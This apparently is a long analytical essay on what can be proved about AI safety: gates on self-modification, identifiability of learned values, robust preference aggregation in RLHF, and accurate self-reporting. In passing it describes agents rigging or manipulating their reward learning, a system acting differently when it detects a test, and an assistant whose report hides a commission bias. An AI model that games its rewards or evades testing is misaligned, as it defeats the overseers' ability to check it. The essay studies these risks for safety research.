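Even a gate that rarely errs may let something dangerous through if it judges enough updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, asks when a gate can go on accepting changes forever while its total risk stays limited. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th change if that change is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

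- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so the total risk stays bounded.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite, so the gate doesn't in effect stop accepting changes.

A constant risk of one in a million violates the first condition, because it adds up without limit. Risks of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on satisfy it, since their sum is about 1.64.

Scrivens first considers a *classifier*, which uses some features of a change to estimate whether it is safe. He assumes that any features a safe change may have could also belong to an unsafe one, so a stricter threshold rejects more of both kinds. Under conditions on how the two distributions differ, a standard inequality gives aₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ, where C and β are constants and β is below 1. For instance, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = 2/3, aₙ is at most C/n^(4/3). Those terms have a finite sum, so the classifier fails the second condition. The proof works whenever δₙ shrinks at least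 as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that it doesn't rule out success for risks that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum.

For a limited number of changes, he calculates a ceiling. Suppose the classifier reduces each change to a single number, and these numbers follow a bell curve for both safe and unsafe changes, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. If the total risk over a million changes may be at most 1, each change is allowed a risk of one in a million. The classifier's threshold must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. Only about one safe change in 11,500 passes that threshold, so the classifier would accept about 87 of the million changes even if all of them were safe.

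He compares this with a *verifier*, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. It starts from a version of the system already shown to be safe, with some margin m. If the margin shrinks by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, then by the Lipschitz argument used for image classifiers, every version closer than m/L is also safe. The verifier accepts exactly those versions, which form a ball around the starting point. Its risk is zero, provided that L is right, and according to Scrivens it accepts about 500,000 changes in a million.

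That figure depends on the assumption that half of all safe changes fall inside the ball. It also includes safe changes whether or not they improve anything. All the accepted versions lie in the same small ball, so the system cannot move far from its starting point unless someone verifies a new centre. Real self-improvement would need a long series of such verifications, and the count of 500,000 does not include the work they require.

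The gap between the two gates also depends on what each is allowed to measure. Checking the distance to a safe version is a simple rule for accepting or rejecting changes. The ceiling does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap that Scrivens assumes for classifiers does not occur there. A classifier that could measure the same distance could accept the same changes. His theorem therefore supports giving gates information that separates safe changes from unsafe ones, and a proof is one way to get it.

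Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, changing 147,456 added parameters and leaving the original 124 million alone. He counted a change as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3 on text held back from training. All 50 changes he tried inside the ball met this criterion, which doesn't measure harm, and he estimates that the verifier would accept 35.2% of safe changes.

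The result is weak evidence for the method. Fifty successes out of fifty are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Of 100 changes outside the ball, 92 were also safe, so most changes of the sizes Scrivens tried would have passed without any gate. He also estimated L from random trials and multiplied it by five for safety, so the claim of zero risk holds only if that estimate is high enough. His estimate of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but he capped the radius at 2.53. If the estimate were right, no failure could occur closer than 97. He reports only that the eight failures lay beyond 1.5 times the capped radius, or about 3.8, so some of them may contradict the estimate. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, he reports mathematically derived limits, which a proof of safety would need.

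## What can be proved about a system that learns its values

The tiling theorems are about preserving a goal function that the agent has from the start. The first commenter under Franklin's interview doubted that this could help an AI that takes nearly all its values from the world. The commenter asked what the system's later view on abortion or gun control is supposed to be consistent with if nobody programs one in.

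The best reply is that the system has to preserve its procedure for learning values, rather than the values it has learned so far. Suppose a thermostat's program contains no target temperature, only a rule for finding one, which is to take the median of the last hundred settings the occupants chose by hand. The rule gives 19 °C in one house and 23 °C in another. Neither number is in the program, but a successor that got a different target from the same hundred settings would still be inconsistent with its parent. In general, write L(E) for the goal function that a learning procedure L derives from evidence E. A successor with the procedure L′ is consistent if

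L′(E) = L(E) for every E.

A system's view on gun control, for example, is consistent with its original learning procedure if that procedure would have reached the same view from the same evidence. This is a claim about two programs, like the claim that a fast sorting routine returns the same lists as a slow one, so a proof may be feasible. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wants the designers' intention to stay fixed while the AI and humanity both change.

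But a procedure that learned the opposite of what people want would pass the same test. Someone would also have to prove that the system can't steer what it learns, that the evidence is enough to identify the right values, and that those values still fit when circumstances change.

### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In their example, a child can ask only one parent to recommend a career, and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. The child can expect to score 10 by a banker's standards but only 1 by a doctor's.

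If the child knows that the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, and show that rigging can make the outcome worse by every standard at once. Suppose that asking the father leads to an outcome worth 10 points on a banker's scale and 1 on a doctor's, and that asking the mother lowers both scores by 2. The child still asks the mother, because it would then score 8 as a banker, which is more than the 1 it would score as a doctor after asking the father. It ends up with 8 instead of 10 on the banker's scale and −1 instead of 1 on the doctor's.

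A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. The agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by swapping them, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose.

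The property worth proving is that the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that what the agent learns depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. For example, a child who learns values from parents who are sure to agree can only find out what they think. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An uninfluenceable process can still teach the agent a bad goal, since a process that based the goal on last year's weather would also be uninfluenceable.

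An agent might also change the people it learns from so that they become easier to please. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, an agent that judges the future by people's present values gains nothing by changing those values, but it also ignores any moral progress people make.

### One choice, three explanations

The agent still has to infer what people value from what they do, even if it has unlimited evidence that it can't influence. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced formally in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour. This requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their choices.

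Suppose Maya can have cake or salad, and takes the cake. At least three explanations fit.

| How Maya chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| She takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| She always takes cake, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the same three explanations fit any behaviour. The first needs only a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. Watching Maya for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Every reward function fits her behaviour if we may assume that she ignores it.

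*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument for why more records can't solve this kind of problem. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records, but cake is right in one and salad in the other. A procedure that relies only on the records brings cake with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. A reliable statement from Maya or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds could settle the question.

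One might hope to exclude the absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails if the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program, or lowest Kolmogorov complexity:

1. Any explanation that fits can reproduce the behaviour, by applying Maya's way of choosing to her rewards. That step takes only a short program, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
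2. A short program can also turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing the rewards and the way of choosing takes only a few more symbols. So even if we had the right explanation, its exact opposite would fit just as well and be almost as simple.

The right explanation is probably much more complex than the three in the table, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values would have to quantify many such biases. The three steps above hold for any programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are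 short.

People often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can derive these from behaviour alone. For example, most of us would assume that someone who eats a cake and then curses herself has made a mistake. Designers can build such assumptions into a learner and use them in a proof, but the proof can't show that the assumptions are correct.

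Practical methods can also fail to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns from several experts and gives each a trust score, which is negative for an expert who consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the reward function and all the trust scores leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Which version the system learns depends on how the designers initialize the reward.

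### What a correct model of choice recovers

Much more is possible once the behavioural model is fixed. A common one, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. For a single choice between cake and salad, with rewards R(c) and R(s), it gives

P(cake) = e^(βR(c)) / (e^(βR(c)) + e^(βR(s))),

where β is a positive number that is higher for people who choose more reliably. If Maya takes cake three times in four, β × (R(c) − R(s)) is ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference between the rewards is then 1.1 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2, so cake is ahead in both cases. The model gets this answer by assuming that β is positive, which excludes the anti-rational explanation from the start.

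When choices extend over many steps, some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under the Boltzmann model, two transformations leave behaviour unchanged:

- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. In effect, it pays for entering a state and charges for leaving it. Over a whole history the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so they are the same for every policy.
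- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. A bet on a fair coin is worth 1 whether the rewards are 2 for heads and 0 for tails or the reverse.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that neither transformation changes how a reward function ranks policies. So if the Boltzmann model is exactly right, the learned reward function ranks all policies the same way the true one does. The same is true of another standard model, *maximal causal entropy*, in which people also place some value on keeping their choices random. A model in which people always choose optimally recovers less of the ranking, because someone who always takes cake never reveals whether they prefer salad or soup.

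The ranking is safe only in the environment where the learning took place. If the coin now lands heads 90% of the time, the bet is worth 1.8 under one set of rewards and 0.2 under the other. Skalse and Abate's longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, but that nobody can guarantee the learned rewards will transfer to a new one.

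### Small errors in the model of choice

No behavioural model of people is exactly right, so a useful guarantee has to tolerate small errors. Errors in β do no harm, because they only rescale the rewards, but Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor can be disastrous.

Suppose a learner models a person as discounting by 0.90 per step, but the true factor is 0.91. Let Φ be 1,000 for one room and 0 everywhere else. Shaping at the assumed factor adds 900 to the reward for entering the room and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. If the person leaves one step later, the discounted sum of these changes is 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 at the assumed factor, so the learner can't distinguish the shaped rewards from the original ones and may return either. At the true factor, the sum is 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which would outweigh original rewards of around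 1.

A slightly wrong model of the consequences of actions is just as dangerous. On a fair coin, rewards of 1,001 for heads and −999 for tails average 1, but if heads comes up 51% of the time, they average 21. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. They prove that for both kinds of mistake, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, and functions that far apart have little in common.

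These are worst cases, and a learner that favoured modest rewards might avoid both examples. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could help, though a restriction is useless if it excludes the true one.

Small errors in measuring the behaviour itself can matter too. If Maya takes cake 50.1% of the time and a sample puts the figure at 49.9%, the learner gets her preference backwards. This matters little if she is nearly indifferent, but it may matter a great deal if she cares strongly and finds the choice confusing. The learner can't tell which is true from her choices alone.

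Choices alone also don't separate what people want from what they believe. Someone who carries an umbrella under a clear sky may mildly dislike rain and expect it, or hate rain and think it unlikely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can't recover rewards, beliefs and discounting together without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to work out when researchers can take the rewards as known, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing.

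*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a theorem about *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The theorem limits their violations to an amount proportional to the error in their utility function, but it assumes a known limit on that error across every possible history. Skalse and Abate's results show that learning from behaviour may not provide such a limit.

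### More realistic people

Recent theorems use more realistic models of people, but each still depends on an assumption about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

They first assume only that the viewer's average *regret*, the gap between what she gets and what the best choice would have given her, shrinks towards zero. A recommender that always predicts her previous choice then does almost as well as she does. If her total regret never exceeds some limit, the recommender's exceeds that limit by at most 1. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes the other kinds of film, because once she watches only thrillers, she gives no further sign of whether she prefers comedies to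 horror films.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that she follows the Boltzmann model and that her estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time. A method based on how often she picks each kind of film then recovers all her rewards with a guaranteed limit on the error. This viewer reveals more because she never entirely stops choosing films she likes less.

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a person who isn't paying full attention relies partly on a default, such as picking the longer answer. If q is the probability that people choose answer A over answer B, the model is

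ln(q / (1 − q)) = η + b(v_A − v_B),

where v_A and v_B are the rewards, b is the amount of attention and η is the pull of the default. Suppose 75% of people choose A, so the left side is about 1.1. They may pay full attention (b = 1) and value A more by 1.1. They may pay no attention and follow a default of 1.1. Or they may value B more by 2, but pay so little attention (b = 0.5) that a default of 2.1 outweighs it. More comparisons of the same kind can't tell these cases apart.

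Asking a different kind of question can sometimes reveal what comparisons between answers can't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that judgements of an answer's quality follow a bell curve, with an average and a spread. Comparisons don't determine either, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The paper proposes also asking how often each answer exceeds two fixed levels of quality. If an answer exceeds level 1 half the time, its average is 1. If it also exceeds level 0 about 84% of the time, its spread is 1, since 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below the average. The proof that this method works covers only the kinds of prompts and answers that occur in the data.

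How developers collect the data also matters. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) shows that preferences are identifiable if, among other conditions, no hidden factor affects both the answers people see and the ones they prefer. It questions whether ordinary data collection meets these conditions. For example, if experts ask harder questions than other users and also like shorter answers, a system might wrongly learn that everyone wants short answers to hard questions.

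All of these theorems prove that if people choose in a certain way, the learner recovers certain facts about their rewards. A proof checker can confirm this conditional statement, but whether people choose that way is a question for psychology, and the answer belongs to the trusted base. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from finite data, but only within one model of choice. If that model is wrong, the method still converges on a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

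*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a person may have no utility function to learn. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be measured against each other. Allowing for uncertainty doesn't answer the objection, because a learner that is unsure *which* utility function Maya has still assumes that she has one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. If the objection is right, a theorem about recovering a person's true utility function can be valid and still not apply, because there is no such function to recover. This problem arises even with a single person, before anyone tries to combine the values of people who disagree.

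### Clean trials and new circumstances

Because ethical properties are so hard to prove, Hibbard proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. Suppose developers test a system n times and see no failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, they can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies

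(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day could fail 300 times daily.

The calculation needs no theory of how the system works, but someone must be able to recognize a failure. For a system that learns values, that judge must already know what people want in each test case. Future cases must also come from the same distribution as the trials. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test would violate this assumption.

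We can still prove a weaker guarantee if we know how much the distribution can change. If no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the trials, failures can be at most ten times as common, which raises the limit from 0.03% to 0.3%. If instead 2% of future cases are of kinds that never came up in the trials, and the rest follow the old distribution, the limit is just over 2%, because all of the new cases might fail. If the distribution can change in any way, there is no guarantee, because the cases that fail may be the only ones that arise.

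This is a serious problem for a powerful system, because its actions create new circumstances. Maya's choices in a cafe provide little evidence about what she would want from a machine that could redesign her city.

Theorems about new circumstances need assumptions about what stays the same. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that determine reward from spurious ones, which might include an answer's length. It proves that a learner can identify the relevant features if circumstances differ only in the spurious ones and the relevant features affect reward in the same way everywhere. These assumptions exclude any change in what people value.

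*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers what an AI agent might do under any model of the world that fits its past behaviour, without settling which model is correct. This gives guarantees for some specific changes of environment. An assistant could treat human values similarly, by acting when the same action is best under every reward function that fits the evidence, and asking when the best action differs between them. Without assumptions about people, it would have to ask every time, because a reward function and its opposite would both fit. To learn anything from the answers, it would also need an assumption about how they relate to what people want.

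## Combining many people's values so that outliers cannot dominate

Even a system that knew exactly what each person valued would have to combine those values when people disagree. A rule for combining them is stable if changing one person's input, or a small share of the inputs, moves the result by at most a stated amount.

Suppose five people score a proposed action 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and −100. The mean is −19.44 and the median is 0.7. The fifth person can push the mean to any value, but the median stays at 0.7 whatever score that person gives.

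Statisticians measure this resistance by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the inputs that someone must control to push the result as far as they like. Controlling one input is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the group grows. Doing it to the median of five scores takes three inputs. If one more person switched to −100, the median would be no lower than 0.6, but if two more did, it would fall to −100. In large groups, the median's breakdown point is about one half.

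A simpler remedy is to restrict the scale. If every score must lie between 0 and 1, one person in n can move the mean by at most 1/n, and the fifth person can lower it only to 0.56 by giving a 0. On this scale, the median can be less stable than the mean. If two people give 0 and two give 1, the fifth person can set the median anywhere from 0 to 1, but can move the mean only between 0.4 and 0.6. The median's high breakdown point limits what a minority can do when the majority roughly agrees, but helps little when opinion is evenly split.

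### Misreporting on a single scale

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Suppose five people share a room, their ideal temperatures are 18, 19, 20, 22 and 23 °C, and each wants the thermostat as close to their own ideal as possible. If the thermostat is set to the mean, it will be at 20.4, and the person who wants 23 can get it by claiming to want 36. If it is set to the median, it will be at 20. Any claim above 20 from that person leaves it there, and a claim below 20 lowers it, so they can't gain by lying, and neither can the other four.

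In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed that if a rule for combining reports uses only people's ideal points, treats everyone alike and is strategyproof, it must be a median of the reports and some fixed extra points. The result requires a single scale on which everyone prefers outcomes nearer their ideal. Someone who would accept 18 or 23 but hates 20 violates that assumption.

### When each person rates only a few options

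An AI system has to compare far more options than anyone can score, so some options may be rated by only one person, whose score is then the median. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) therefore require a property they call *Lipschitz resilience*. Removing one voter's scores must change each option's result by at most a chosen limit L, so F malicious voters can change it by at most F × L. They prove that neither the mean nor the median has this property when scores are unrestricted.

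Their replacement for the median is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + … ,

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the scores. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away the score is, and the first term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. Removing a voter changes the total pull by at most 1, so the balance point moves by at most L.

With L = 0.1, a lone voter who gives −100 to an option that nobody else has rated moves its result from 0 to −0.1. In the five-score example, four voters pull the result up and one pulls it down, which gives 0.3, compared with 0.4 without the outlier. Both are well below 0.7 because a few votes are too weak to overcome the pull towards zero. With twenty times as many voters giving scores in the same proportions, the result would be 0.7.

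People also use scales differently, since one reviewer's 9 may be another's 6. The full algorithm, Mehestan, first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then uses the options that pairs of people have both rated to find a common scale, limiting each person's influence at every step. The main theorem has two parts:

- Discarding one voter's scores changes each option's result by at most L.
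- The algorithm recovers the voters' shared preferences, up to a change of scale, under three conditions. All voters have the same preferences apart from their personal scales, every two voters have rated some pair of options that each of them scored differently, and every option has more than N₀ = (8/L) × (D/d)² scores. Here D is the largest difference between two options' true scores, and d is the smallest difference that isn't zero.

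For four options with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, D is 4 and d is 1. With L = 0.1, N₀ is 1,280, and a limit ten times stricter would need ten times as many scores. The theorem may overstate how many scores are needed. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, setting L to 0.1 lost little accuracy when everyone was honest, and made the results less affected by malicious voters when there were some.

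The theorem limits the influence of each account, so a person with several accounts can have more influence than a person with one. When L is 0.1, ten thousand fake accounts can move a score by up to 1,000. Whatever stops people from opening extra accounts therefore belongs to the trusted base. The guarantee of recovery also covers only unanimous preferences. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no resilient algorithm can always recover a view that only a majority shares.

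### What pooled comparisons do by default

Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers usually pool the comparisons from all raters and fit one reward function to them with the Boltzmann model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the data omit something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, the learned rewards rank the answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can give any answer any score.

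Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that fitted rewards rank answers in the same order as Borda counts, and they trace its main step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Fitting adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the two orders match.

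Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. The system learns to prefer B, which nobody ranks last, although most people think A is best. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice, which seems like routine data cleaning. The system then ranks answers by how many of these pairwise contests they win, and A comes first.

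Borda counting is stable because each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the rater feels, and one rater in n can change an answer's count by at most 1/n. But strong needs therefore count for no more than mild preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families, on topics such as the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant slightly annoys 80% of users, lowering their utility by 1 each, and raises the utility of the rest by 20 each. Including it raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

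They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers can't sort users into groups and learn what each group wants, because users are often anonymous and may each make only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough under some conditions on how preferences vary.

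### Strategic and corrupted raters

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the example with three answers, A's supporters can pretend to like C more than B. If more than a third of them do, B's Borda count falls below 0.6 and A wins.

Methods that take account of how strongly people feel can be even easier to manipulate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) examines methods that estimate each rater's rewards separately before combining them. In one of its examples, put in everyday terms, Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about accuracy. One answer scores 0.5 for both, and another scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for accuracy. If both are honest, a system that averages their preferences picks the balanced answer. If Ana claims to dislike accuracy as much as Ben likes it, their views on accuracy cancel out and the short,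 inaccurate answer wins. Ana's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

Full protection against strategic misreporting can greatly reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, which covers rules that can select any of three or more options, don't use chance, and have to work whatever preferences people have. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting to such a rule, it must always choose the favourite of one fixed person. The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat's median because that rule doesn't have to work for every possible set of preferences.

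Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar escape. They estimate how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, take the median for each feature separately, and choose cautiously in view of the remaining uncertainty. They assume that the system can adjust every feature independently, so that, for instance, making answers shorter never requires making them less accurate. The most that a rater can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. With d features, the loss of welfare is at most of the order of

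√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term is also multiplied by a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The first term also relies on the median of many raters being close to their average. If 80% of them give a feature no weight and 20% give it a weight of 10, the median stays at 0 and the average at 2, however many raters there are.

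Another escape is to pick a person at random for each question and answer as that person would. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only when that person is picked. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pooled training has the same average effect on welfare as this rule, if the model chooses between pairs of answers with the probabilities it has learned and is given the same mix of questions as in training. The training is then strategyproof as long as raters always choose the answer they prefer. The incentive to lie returns when developers train the system to seek the highest-scoring answer among many, as the example with A, B and C shows.

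When a small group badly needs something that most people mildly dislike, picking people at random can still produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no conflict this extreme, and only limited welfare loss, in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Some raters may give false answers without trying to gain anything. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a bound on the error when an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the data, for any ε below one half. Part of the bound grows in proportion to √ε and does not shrink as more data arrive. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an adversary who sees each answer before deciding whether to reverse it. Its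 method requires an upper limit on the number of reversals, which in practice someone would have to guess.

### When the outlier is right

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s, limits what any rule based on rankings can achieve. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a single group ranking and also meet these conditions:

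- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Borda counting violates the condition about pairs. B beats A in the example above, but if C is removed, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Majority votes on each pair meet all three conditions but may not produce a ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A proof can confirm that a rule has the properties its designers chose, but the designers still have to decide which property to give up.

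Rules that use scores avoid Arrow's theorem, but someone has to decide how one person's 0.7 compares with another's. Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 1 prevents exaggeration, but it also gives a student whose education depends on a grant no more weight than a student who finds the issue boring.

The score of −100 in the opening example may also be honest. Perhaps four people would gain a little from the action and the fifth would lose a home. The median is still 0.7, because it ignores how extreme the lowest score is, whether or not that score is honest. In a society that accepted slavery, the people who condemned it were outliers too. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases from a malicious vote.

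One response is to set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the chatbot preferences of 2,387 people. Without a floor, maximising total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, and so did the two rules based on pooling or random picks. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off. If people's own reports determine what counts as harm to them, floors also give outliers back much of the power that stable rules take away.

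The choice of raters also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that counting only the most consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 17 prompts, and counting only the least consistent reversed it for 11. The stability theorems take the list of raters as given, so they don't address how to choose them.

This is why the third commenter under Franklin's interview thought that a proof of stable aggregation would have to wait for a better understanding of metaethics. Mathematicians can already prove that a rule is stable, but someone also has to specify whose values count and how to compare them. If moral claims can be true or false, people's scores are partly like measurements, and discarding an extreme one may remove an error or the only correct answer. If moral claims only express attitudes, there is no error to remove, and limiting one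 person's influence needs another justification, such as fairness. Whoever sets L has to take a position on this before the proof begins, because L limits how far anyone can change the result, whether they are lying or have been badly harmed.

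## Proving that a system reports its values accurately

A system could combine people's values by a provably stable rule and still describe the result wrongly. The last property on the third commenter's list is that a system's debugging output, which it prints for programmers to inspect, should accurately report the values it has learned. A report is accurate if it matches what drives the system's choices, even if people don't want those choices. Accuracy matters most when the system has learned the wrong values, because an accurate report lets people correct them before the system acts.

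### A program that keeps its values in one table

Suppose an assistant ranks flats for a client. It has learned weights of 5 for quiet, 3 for light and 1 for low rent, and keeps them in a table. Each flat has a score out of ten for each feature.

```
value(flat) = table.quiet * flat.quiet
            + table.light * flat.light
            + table.rent  * flat.rent

choose(flats): return the flat with the highest value
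report():      print table
```

We can show that the report is accurate by proving three things:

1. The report prints the whole table exactly as it stands.
2. The choice depends only on the table and the flats' scores.
3. Nothing changes the table between the report and the choices it describes.

The second is a form of noninterference, with the rest of the program's memory in place of the secret. Write C(T, m, x) for the choice the program makes with table T, other memory m and scores x. We need

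C(T, m₁, x) = C(T, m₂, x) for all T, m₁, m₂ and x.

A type checker can prove this for such a short program by tracing which variables can affect the result. Anyone who has the report and the scores can then work out which flat the assistant will choose. The proof doesn't require a theory of what is good, so the third commenter was too pessimistic about programs like this.

But the proof takes the scores as given, and they can reflect a value that the report omits. Suppose the part of the program that estimates light adds two points whenever the landlord pays a commission. Such a flat gains 3 × 2 = 6 points of value, so the assistant favours those landlords although the table doesn't mention commissions. To rule this out, the proof must also cover the estimates, and someone has to specify what a correct estimate of light is. The labels can also mislead. If the program calculates "quiet" from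 the distance to the nearest road, a client may misunderstand an accurate report.

### Why a large network has no such table

Programmers call a program *reflective* if it can obtain descriptions of its own data as well as use the data. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model uses its internal states in everything it does, but that doesn't show that it can represent and describe them.

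Training adjusts billions of weights to improve a network's outputs. Nothing in that process puts the network's values in one place or makes its statements about itself depend on whatever drives its choices. The same weights may affect many kinds of choice, and which weights matter may vary with the situation. A list of all the weights would be an accurate report, but nobody could understand it.

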